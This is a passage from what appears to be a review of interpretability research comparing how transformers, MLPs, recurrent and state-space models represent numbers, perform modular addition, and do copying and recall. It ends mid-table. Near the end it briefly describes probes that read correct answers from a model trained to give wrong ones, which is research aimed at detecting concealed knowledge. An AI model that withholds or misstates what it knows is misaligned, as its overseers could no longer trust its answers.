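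The LSTM gives reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of structure, because it learned from the same co-occurrences as the transformer but did not separate numbers by last digit. The theory does not cover last digits. If the co-occurrence of two numbers depended only on the distance between them and fell steadily with it, 20 would resemble 21 more than 30, and nothing would produce a peak at period 10. Both studies still fit the view that the structure comes from co-occurrence, though in Fu's experiments the architecture and optimiser also affected how much of that structure a network learned.

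### From readable to used

Other researchers have confirmed the shared pattern, though only in transformers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies, which was not true of embeddings for randomly chosen tokens. The exact figure means little, because the researchers picked 63 as the largest number that gave perfect agreement.

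They also tested whether models can use numbers in this form. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they shifted its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the result shows that the models can use such patterns, but it doesn't show that imprecise patterns had caused the errors.

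At least one model seems to add and subtract accurately without the wave-like pattern. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that the number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B hardly resemble waves, yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions. The later comparison excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, so it did not include this exception.

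A linear probe can show that a model could use a structure in a calculation, but not whether it does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) described how a language model adds numbers by manipulating periodic features. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its circular representation of the months to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Moving six steps around the circle would give the answer directly.

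The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of its activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The researchers could not find the circle at the point where the model combines the two inputs, but they found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 there. Changing those waves changed the month the model named, although the researchers had to amplify them tenfold.

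So this transformer appears to calculate with the base-10 waves but not with the circle, even though the circle is easy to read and seems suited to the calculation. Running the same intervention on Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet would show whether they also calculate with the last digits that a probe can read from their embeddings.

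## Whether different architectures learn the same algorithm for modular addition

Feucht's group traced part of a calculation in a model with eight billion parameters, but researchers have traced nearly every step of modular addition in much smaller networks. The task is to compute (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing a + b by n. On a 12-hour clock, 5 hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

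Modular addition became the usual test of whether networks learn the same algorithm, partly because there are only n² possible sums modulo n, so researchers can check a network on all of them. Researchers also wanted to explain an odd behaviour called grokking, in which small transformers first memorise the training sums and get new sums right only much later.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a one-layer transformer that had learned addition mod 113 from 30% of the possible sums. Its embeddings place the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. The network adds the angles of the two numbers and uses the resulting angle to find the answer. This algorithm is now known as the Clock.

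To see how it works, take n = 12 and the sum 1 + 3. Each number takes up 30°, so 1 is at x = 30° and 3 is at y = 90°. The embeddings hold the cosine and sine of each angle, and multiplying them gives the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The angle of the sum is 120°. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(120° − 30°c), which is 1 for c = 4, 0.87 for 3 and 5, and lower for the rest.

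The right answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next best here, and with n = 113 the margin on such a circle would be far smaller. The network used five circles, each with a different frequency k. A circle with frequency k places the number a at an angle of 360° × ka/n. Each circle's score is highest for the right answer, but the scores for wrong answers vary between circles, so adding the five scores widens the margin. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

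Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second algorithm. They found it in a transformer whose attention they had fixed so that it weighted both numbers equally. Such attention can add the two embeddings but can't multiply them, so the network works with the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. For 1 and 3, the midpoint is (0.43, 0.75). The identity

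cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

and a matching one for sines give its position. Its angle is (x + y)/2, or 60°, and its distance from the centre is cos((x − y)/2), or 0.87. The MLP layer doubles the angle to 120°, which again points to 4, but the distance of 0.87 remains as a factor in the score.

ReLU units can approximately double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. Doubling the midpoint angle also gives the right answer when a sum wraps around. For 10 + 6, which equals 4 mod 12, the midpoint is at 240°, and doubling it gives 480°, the same direction as 120°, which is the angle for 4.

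All the sums in this table equal 4 mod 12.

| Sum | Angle between the two numbers | Clock's score for 4 | Pizza's score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm's confidence thus depends on a − b. When the two numbers lie opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum, so the algorithm can't use it to compute the sum. Extra circles help because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another when n is prime.

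### What attention and width change

Zhong and colleagues tested the distinction by deleting all but a few circles from the embeddings of networks trained on addition mod 59. With one circle left, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles.

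They then trained networks whose attention weights were α times the learned weights plus (1 − α) times the fixed ones. Networks with low α mostly learned the Pizza and those with high α mostly learned the Clock, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks the change came at a higher α. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, they found a Pizza even in a network with fully learned attention. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

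These two labels cover only a minority of the networks. The embeddings passed the test for circles in 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of deeper ones. Some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study. The test was strict, so some networks that failed may have had imperfect circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular embeddings as a robust regularity of the task, citing seven studies.

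### One family of algorithms with many members

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Another is the 120 ways to reorder five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups:

1. Represent the operations a and b as matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for a followed by b.
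3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the inverse of c's matrix and add up the diagonal entries.

The total is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(x + y − z), twice the Clock's score, where z is the angle of c.

Every group has a limited list of basic sets of matrices, which correspond to the circles in modular addition. In a network trained to combine reorderings of five items, two of these sets accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. But which sets a network used, how many it used, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality, meaning that networks follow the same principles but the components they use are somewhat arbitrary. So if an MLP and a transformer use different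 frequencies, the difference may come from the seed rather than the architecture.

The account may not hold for every group. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, point out that Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found that they sort the reorderings into cosets (equal-sized classes of related elements) instead of multiplying matrices.

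### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken and colleagues argue that cosets also explain modular addition, and that MLPs, Clocks and Pizzas all implement versions of one algorithm. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder after division by 12. For example, 1 + 3 has remainder 1 after division by 3 and remainder 0 after division by 4, and 4 is the only number in both the first coset (1, 4, 7, 10) and the second (0, 4, 8).

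This doesn't work directly for a prime such as 59, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. But a unit that follows a wave around the circle is active for all the numbers near the wave's peaks, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. One frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

A network needs few frequencies for this. Suppose it uses m frequencies chosen at random, so that the right answer scores m. McCracken and colleagues proved that the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

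m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance of a margin of one tenth (ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.1) when n = 59, and eight are enough when n = 5,900.

The researchers trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. Under most training settings, they could replace the units with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. They also trained networks with n = 66, which does have smaller factors, and every architecture favoured frequencies that match exact cosets.

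The prediction fails for MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding either learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Attention can't explain the difference, since none of these MLPs has any. Architecture families may still differ in how much they concentrate on a few frequencies. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embeddings but only about 75% in two MLPs, though this comparison used one seed per network.

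This account does not conflict with Zhong's, because it does not specify how the units compute their waves. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They allow that Clocks and Pizzas may be different implementations of the same algorithm.

### Discs and a torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock algorithm does not occur naturally in networks trained on modular addition. They compared four kinds of network, training 703 of each on addition mod 59: transformers with fixed attention, transformers with learned attention, MLPs that sum the two input embeddings, and MLPs that concatenate them.

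In all four, the input to a unit in the first MLP layer is close to

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ)

where x and y are the angles of a and b on one circle, and φ and ψ are constants of that unit. If φ equals ψ in every unit, the whole set of units depends on only two numbers, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and they fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the units depend on cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

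An MLP that sums the embeddings always produces a disc, because it applies the same weights to both numbers. An MLP that concatenates them has separate weights for each number and learned a torus. Both kinds of transformer learned discs. In the plotted examples, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in each disc, while four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variation in the torus. One of the discs came from a network that Zhong's group had published as a Clock.

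Concatenation therefore changes the first-layer representation more than learned attention does. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed that concatenating MLPs behave very differently from summing ones. Networks can solve the task using the torus. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent φ and ψ does so with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) models concatenating MLPs with either cosines or square waves, which aren't smooth, and proves that both versions reach perfect accuracy in the limit of infinite width.

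The outputs of networks with fixed attention are also less distinctive than the Pizza label suggests. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, fitted both formulas to the output scores of such a network. The Clock's formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza's (1 would be a perfect fit). The reason is that most units also contain a weaker wave with twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to

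−cos(x − y) cos(x + y − z)

to the score for each answer. When a and b lie opposite each other, −cos(x − y) is 1, so the term favours the right answer exactly where the Pizza fails. Zhong's formula had fitted well because they deleted all but one circle first, which removed the doubled frequency. So a published Clock has a Pizza's first layer, and a supposed Pizza has a Clock's outputs.

### When two algorithms count as the same

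To see how similar the two kinds of transformer are, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the networks on three measures, including the two that Zhong's group had used to tell Clocks from Pizzas. The table gives the statistical distance between groups of networks, where 0 means no difference.

| Measure | Fixed and learned attention | Summing and concatenating MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate each unit most | 0.03 | 0.29 |
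| Dependence of the score on a − b | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Symmetry of the effects of a and b on the output | 0.78 | 1.35 |

The researchers conclude that the transformers are very close on all measures, but this is hard to reconcile with the last row. They also report that with learned attention, some first-layer units respond to a + b, which requires multiplication. Learned attention thus seems to perform a small part of the Clock algorithm's computation before a layer that otherwise resembles the Pizza algorithm's.

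Their evidence also consists mostly of recorded activations. They did not repeat Zhong's experiment of deleting circles, which showed that the two networks fail on different sums. They also trained with smaller batches and on 90% of the sums instead of 80%. Zhong found that small changes in training settings can change the algorithm, so the new networks may not be typical of the old ones. However, the disc in the published Clock suggests that the settings don't fully explain the results.

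Much of the dispute is about how finely to describe an algorithm.

| Description | What it rules out | Which networks match |
|---|---|---|
| A map from a torus to a circle | embeddings that are not circular | all four kinds |
| Approximate Chinese remainder | using about n/2 frequencies | MLPs with embeddings, transformers |
| Disc or torus in the first layer | the other shape | all except concatenating MLPs |
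| Clock or Pizza | a score that depends on a − b, or one that doesn't | varies between runs |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the first description to argue that all four kinds of network are universal after all. They propose that each approximates the map from (cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y) to (cos(x + y), sin(x + y)). But this map is just modular addition written for points on circles, so any network that has circular embeddings and answers correctly must compute it. The description can fail only if the embeddings aren't circular, as was true of most of Zhong's networks by their strict test.

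The Chinese remainder account is more informative because it makes a testable prediction about how many frequencies a network needs, and this prediction fails for one kind of MLP. Unlike the Clock and the Pizza, it doesn't predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. Those two finer descriptions are therefore the relevant ones for judging whether a finding about a transformer's errors applies to an MLP.

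A more general description can still be a discovery if it predicts something new. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer learned to do modular multiplication by adding exponents. Mod 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers had thought that networks use a different and messier method for multiplication than for addition, because the embeddings contained nearly every frequency when the numbers were in their usual order. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the transformer's embeddings contained only a few frequencies. The new description predicted this pattern, which nobody had seen in the weights.

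Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) still lists angle addition, Pizza and the approximate Chinese remainder theorem as separate algorithms. *Assign and Add* (2026) gives some support for similarity across architecture families. It describes a unit in a transformer's second layer that almost perfectly matches a formula for units in a standalone MLP.

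### Recurrent and state-space networks

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) provides the best evidence from outside MLPs and transformers. Rangamani trained a recurrent network with tanh units and no attention or gates on addition mod 113. The network read a, then b, then an equals sign, and its embeddings, hidden states and output weights all used the same six frequencies. Deleting any one frequency left accuracy above 99%, deleting four reduced it to 28%, and deleting all six reduced it to chance.

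Rangamani concluded that the network uses Nanda's algorithm because its final state contains the cosine and sine of the summed angle, with errors below 2%. However, a network could reach that state through either a disc or a torus. Examining the state just after the network reads b could show which one it uses. A torus seems more likely because a recurrent network applies different weights to its previous state and its new input, much as a concatenating MLP has separate weights for each number.

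We know that Mamba can learn modular addition, but not which algorithm it learns. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that four-layer MLPs, LSTMs and Mamba models all grok addition mod 97. The weight decay needed for grokking varies about tenfold across the architectures tested, and the paper does not claim that they share a mechanism. Grokking is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because some models that are not neural networks also grok modular arithmetic (*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, 2026).

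Adding only two numbers also leaves few ways for architectures to differ. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of combining a sequence of k group elements, and proves that a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with k to learn it perfectly. The paper also constructs a recurrent network that combines the elements one at a time in k steps, and a deep network that combines neighbouring pairs in about log₂ k layers. To add eight numbers, the recurrent network would keep a running total, while the deep network would compute four sums, then two, then one. Both could represent the numbers on the same circles, but their intermediate results would differ.

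## Copying and recall with and without attention

Attention plays little role in adding two numbers, but it should matter far more when a network must find and repeat something it read earlier, because a transformer can access every earlier token, while a recurrent network has only what its state has kept. If transformers and recurrent networks run different algorithms, the difference is likely to appear in copying.

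### The induction circuit in a transformer

Suppose a language model reads "Ada Quill met Tom and Ada", with one token per word. "Quill" is a good guess for the next word because it followed "Ada" the last time. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described how transformers make such guesses with two attention heads (a head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer):

1. In one layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and adds what it finds to the residual stream. At "Quill", the stream now records that the word before was "Ada".
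2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" searches for positions whose previous word was "Ada". Only "Quill" matches.
3. The induction head copies "Quill" from that position, which raises its score as the next word.

The induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head, because it searches for a label that the previous-token head writes. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) recounts that induction heads form in transformers with at least two layers. When they form, the training loss drops noticeably and the model suddenly gets better at in-context learning, or picking up a pattern or task from the prompt without changing the weights. The circuit works even for pairs of words that never occurred together in training.

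### How Mamba does the same job

Wang and colleagues, who matched the features of Pythia and Mamba, also looked for this circuit in their 24-layer Mamba model. Their texts were made of random tokens, with the two occurrences of "Ada" between 8 and 128 positions apart. They made a copy of each text with "Quill" changed to another word, ran the model on both, and moved activations from the changed run into the original one. If moving an activation lowered the score for "Quill", that activation carried information about which word to repeat.

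| Activation replaced | Fall in the score for the right token |
|---|---|
| State of layer 17, just before the second "Ada" | 8.1 to 10.2 |
| State of layer 20, just before the second "Ada" | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Input to layer 17's state at "Quill" | about 0 |
| Input to layer 17's state at "met" | 9.1 to 16.8 |

The information thus enters the state of layer 17 at "met", one position after the word it concerns. Mamba's short convolution makes this possible by mixing each token with the three before it. Changing either "Ada" or "Quill" where it entered the convolution lowered the score by 8 to 15. So the convolution blends the two words at "met", the state stores the pair, and the model retrieves "Quill" from the state at the second "Ada".

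The convolution at "Quill" already covers both words, so Mamba could store the pair one step sooner, and Wang and colleagues don't know why it doesn't. They saw the same delay on sentences such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to", where information about each name entered the state at the following token.

Wang's group concluded that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but the group compared the circuits by eye and did not measure their similarity.

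### The same steps in different places

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models on associative recall, in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values, then repeats one key, and the model must give its value. For example, the answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3. They changed the key in the list so that the models could no longer answer, then restored the original activations at the input to the second layer, one position at a time. The table gives the probability of the right answer for models with 256 units per layer, on prompts with 32 pairs.

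| Model | Intact prompt | Key changed | Restored at the value (3) | Restored at the final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

In the transformer, the first layer attaches the key to the value, and the second layer looks up the value, as in the induction circuit. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, does the same. In Mamba, the first layer performs both steps, so the information has already reached the final C by the second layer.

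Mamba failed the task without its convolution or with a convolution window of one token, but a window of two tokens was enough for it to learn. The convolution carried the key to the value's position in only one of the trained Mamba models, which is consistent with the delay Wang found.

Mamba also learned a harder task, with generated text in which a key and its value need not be neighbours, even without the convolution. It then used a two-layer circuit like the transformer's. The one-layer circuit therefore seems to depend on the convolution, not only on the lack of attention.

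All these models first associate the key with the value and then retrieve the value, so they share an algorithm at that level of description. But transformers store the pair at the value's position, while Mamba usually stores it elsewhere.

### Without the short convolution

When Lahoti and colleagues dropped the short convolution from Mamba-3, they changed the state update so that it includes the previous token as well as the current one:

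hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

The paper describes this change as a convolution of width two inside the recurrence. Combined with constants added to B and C, it made the old short convolution unnecessary. In a model with 440 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 16.68 with neither change and 15.72 with both. Restoring the short convolution alongside both changes raised perplexity slightly, to 15.85.

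Mamba-3's update probably can't do what the convolution does for recall in the original Mamba. To store "after Ada comes Quill", a model has to multiply a key made from "Ada" by a value made from "Quill". In the original Mamba, the keys (B) and values (x) both come from the output of the convolution, so each can contain both words. Mamba-3's update adds Ada's key times Ada's value to Quill's key times Quill's value, but it never multiplies one word's key by the other's value.

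A single Mamba-3 layer therefore has no direct way to form the pair. It may need an earlier layer to copy the previous word into the residual stream, which would make Mamba-3 more like a transformer than the original Mamba is. Repeating Wang's experiment on Mamba-3 would test this. So far, the one-position delay has been found only in models with the short convolution.

### The limit on copying

Recalling one word is easier than repeating a whole text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that no model with a fixed-size state can copy arbitrarily long texts, whatever its weights. Once such a model has read the text, everything it writes depends only on its state, so it can produce at most one copy for each possible state. If the state can take |S| values, and the text consists of L random tokens from an alphabet of size D, then

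probability of an error ≥ 1 − |S|/Dᴸ

For example, a state of 10 bits has 1,024 possible values, but there are 26³ = 17,576 strings of three letters, so the model must fail on at least 94% of them. Real states are much larger. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

A transformer avoids this limit because its store of past tokens grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that takes the last n tokens it has written, finds where they occurred in the input, and copies the token that came next. This extends induction from matching one token to matching n. It can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the input. For random text, the probability of that is below L²/Dⁿ, where L is the length of the text and D is the number of possible tokens. With 300 random letters and n = 5, it is under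 0.8%.

Neither result shows what networks learn, so the researchers trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters. They also trained a 40-million-parameter LSTM, the largest LSTM they could train successfully.

| Task | Transformers | Mamba and LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Copy up to 300 tokens | learned quickly | Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples; the LSTM failed |
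| Copy longer texts after training on at most 50 tokens | accuracy fell gradually | accuracy fell to zero almost at once |
| Find what followed a phrase, given after the text | worked well up to 100 tokens after training on 30 | poor beyond the training length |
| Find what followed a phrase, given before the text | depended on the position code | perfect beyond the training length |

The last two rows show that the recurrent models can do the lookup itself. When the phrase comes first, they can search for it as they process the text and ignore everything else, but when it comes last, they have to store the whole text in case any part of it is needed.

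The transformers' success also depended on how they encoded position. With an encoding designed for this kind of lookup, a transformer trained on strings of at most 50 tokens copied strings of 1,000 almost perfectly. It began to fail when the text contained repeated runs of five or more tokens, which suggests that it had learned a lookup much like the constructed one, with n close to 5.

Pretrained models showed the same gap. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia and Mamba models a list of names and phone numbers, then asked for one person's number. When the list had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than Pythia models of the same size, so average prediction error can hide a large difference in recall.

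The proof alone doesn't explain this result, because the larger Mamba models have enough room in their states to store the texts they failed to copy. They don't seem to learn to use that room for exact storage during training. They copied ordinary prose more accurately than the same words in random order, as we would expect if they keep a compressed version of the text.

### A few heads do most of the work

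If recall depends on a small part of each network, a large gap in performance could come from a small difference in mechanism. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found evidence for this in models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the model answers by giving the letter of the right option.

Researchers describe a two-part mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions. A gather head condenses each option into its last token, the line break. An aggregate head in a later layer then compares the four line breaks and passes on the one that fits the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, the researchers first removed the later layers, which hardly affected its MMLU score. The remaining network scored 66%, and disabling either of two heads reduced this to about 25%, the score from guessing.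 Its score on knowledge tests that don't ask for a letter stayed at 39%.

State-space layers have no attention heads, but they can be written as matrices that give the influence of each earlier token on each later one. Bick and colleagues used these matrices to find the same two-part mechanism in Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. The models largely kept their accuracy when the chosen heads could pass information only along the proposed routes.

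| Reduced model | Aggregate heads kept | Share of its MMLU score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba) | 4 | 86% |

State-space models thus seem to need more heads and still perform worse. Their matrices are smoother, so an aggregate head that should select only one line break also selects the tokens next to it.

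Llamba is weak evidence for universality because its developers trained it to imitate Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence because it was not trained to imitate a transformer.

Bick's group says the two families share a mechanism, while Arora's group says they differ. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Arora's models, which had at most three layers and learned an artificial task. The two groups also describe the mechanism at different levels. Bick's description doesn't specify how a head matches a key to a value, so a transformer and a Mamba model could both fit it even if one matched them in two layers and the other in one.

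### Adding a little attention

Researchers can use hybrid models, which combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, to test which tasks come to depend on attention during training. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from aggregating information, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on tests of knowledge stayed at about 70%. The unchanged Mamba-2 layers did not make up for the loss.

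Adding attention had the opposite effect. The researchers trained each layer of a version of Llamba separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. This version scored 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. Replacing one head with Llama's original raised the score to 44%, and replacing the whole layer containing that head raised it to 50%. Replacing other layers had little effect or lowered the score.

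Lahoti and colleagues tested hybrids with five Mamba-3 layers for each attention layer. All the models in this table have about 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on the same text.

| Retrieval test | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured data (SWDE) | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Unstructured data (FDA) | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
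| Question answering (TQA) | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

The hybrid beat the transformer on three of the four tests with far fewer attention layers, so recall doesn't require attention throughout a network.

Attention did not help the transformer on texts longer than those it had trained on. In a simpler test, the models had to find one planted item in 4,096 tokens, twice the training length. Mamba-3 succeeded 88% of the time and the transformer never did, possibly because of its position encoding. The hybrid, which had no position encoding, succeeded 36% of the time, and adding a normalisation step raised this to 100%.

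### Learning from examples in the prompt

Induction is a simple form of in-context learning. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) tested whether other forms need attention. They trained thirteen architectures from scratch, including LSTMs, convolutional networks, Mamba and transformers. Each prompt gave examples of a new task, such as pairs (x, y) from an unknown linear function, and ended with an x whose y the model had to predict.

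Every architecture learned the easier versions of associative recall, linear regression and classification, but their results differed on the harder versions. With 31 examples, the transformers, Mamba and RetNet (a relative of linear attention) matched ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Older recurrent networks came close only with a few training settings. Mamba had the highest accuracy on classification when the prompt contained 255 examples.

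When prompts contained more examples than those used in training, the transformers and several state-space models got much worse, while LSTMs and convolutional networks declined less. An ideal learner would improve with more examples, so none of these networks seems to have learned a fully general procedure.

In-context learning doesn't even require recurrence if the prompt has a fixed length. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that MLPs, given enough computation, did almost as well as the best possible method on in-context regression. They failed when the prompt contained too many examples. One likely reason is that an MLP has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn to process examples separately at each one.

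Some tasks require counting instead of copying. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained models on sequences of 0s and 1s in which the chance of each symbol depends on the previous one. The probabilities change from sequence to sequence, so the model has to estimate them from the prompt. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate that symbol j comes next is

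(nⱼ + 1)/(n + 2)

where n is the number of times the current symbol has occurred before and nⱼ is the number of times j followed it. In the sequence 0 1 0 1 1 0, the current symbol is 0, which has occurred twice before and was followed by 1 both times. The estimate for 1 is therefore 3/4.

A one-layer Mamba-2 model learned this rule almost exactly. A one-layer transformer failed, while a two-layer transformer came close. The difference again came from the convolution, which combines each symbol with the one before it so that Mamba-2 can count pairs in a single layer. Without the convolution the model failed, but a stripped-down version that kept it and dropped the gating succeeded. When each symbol depended on the previous k, the convolution had to cover at least k + 1 symbols.

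### Early and late tokens

Recall accuracy also depends on position in both Transformers and Mamba. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested Falcon-Mamba-7B on lists such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." by asking whom one of the people likes. Accuracy was highest for facts near the start (primacy) and near the end (recency), and lowest in the middle.

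Both effects follow from how quickly the state decays. Each channel is one entry of the layer's input and has its own part of the state. If a channel keeps 90% of its contents at each step, 0.5% remains after 50 steps, so it mostly holds information from recent tokens. A channel that keeps 99.9% at each step still has 95% after 50 steps. Airlangga and colleagues found a small group of these slowly decaying channels, concentrated in a few layers. When they blocked these channels from carrying the first fact forward, recall of that fact fell sharply, whereas blocking the same number of random channels had little effect. Inserting random words before the question removed much of the recall advantage for recent facts.

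Transformers show similar effects for different reasons. Airlangga and colleagues cite earlier work that traces primacy to attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive far more attention than their content warrants. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is visible from every position. Mamba has no softmax attention, so it can't have sinks of this kind. Both families can therefore recall the middle of a list poorly without sharing a mechanism, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

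### Which research tools carry over

Some methods for studying transformers need only a residual stream. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies three of them to Mamba and RWKV, the recurrent language model that Wang's group also studied:

- **Steering vectors.** Researchers average the difference in the residual stream between examples with and without some behaviour, such as making up facts, then add it to the stream to change what the model does.
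- **The tuned lens.** A linear probe at each layer predicts the next token, which shows how the model's prediction develops. In transformers, these predictions get more accurate with depth.
- **Probes for hidden knowledge.** After researchers train a model to give wrong answers, a simple probe can still read the right answer from its activations.

The paper presents this work as a reproduction of the transformer findings. This is consistent with the close match between Pythia's and Mamba's features, because all three methods work on activations at individual positions and don't depend on how information reached those positions.

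Methods that follow information from one token to another are harder to transfer to models without attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that many techniques don't directly apply to Mamba and RWKV. Tracing causes through successive state updates is one of the open questions it lists. Wang, Arora and Bick all traced some of the information passing between tokens, but they had to examine states, convolutions or reconstructed matrices instead of reading attention weights.

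### What attention is needed for

Recall over short distances doesn't seem to need a stored copy of every earlier token. The Based architecture handled it with linear attention, and Bondaschi's group found that linear attention did about as well as softmax attention at counting pairs. A model can also choose which tokens to keep without comparing them with one another. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that the gate in a simplified Mamba learns to favour the tokens that determine the label.

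| Behaviour | What it seems to require |
|---|---|
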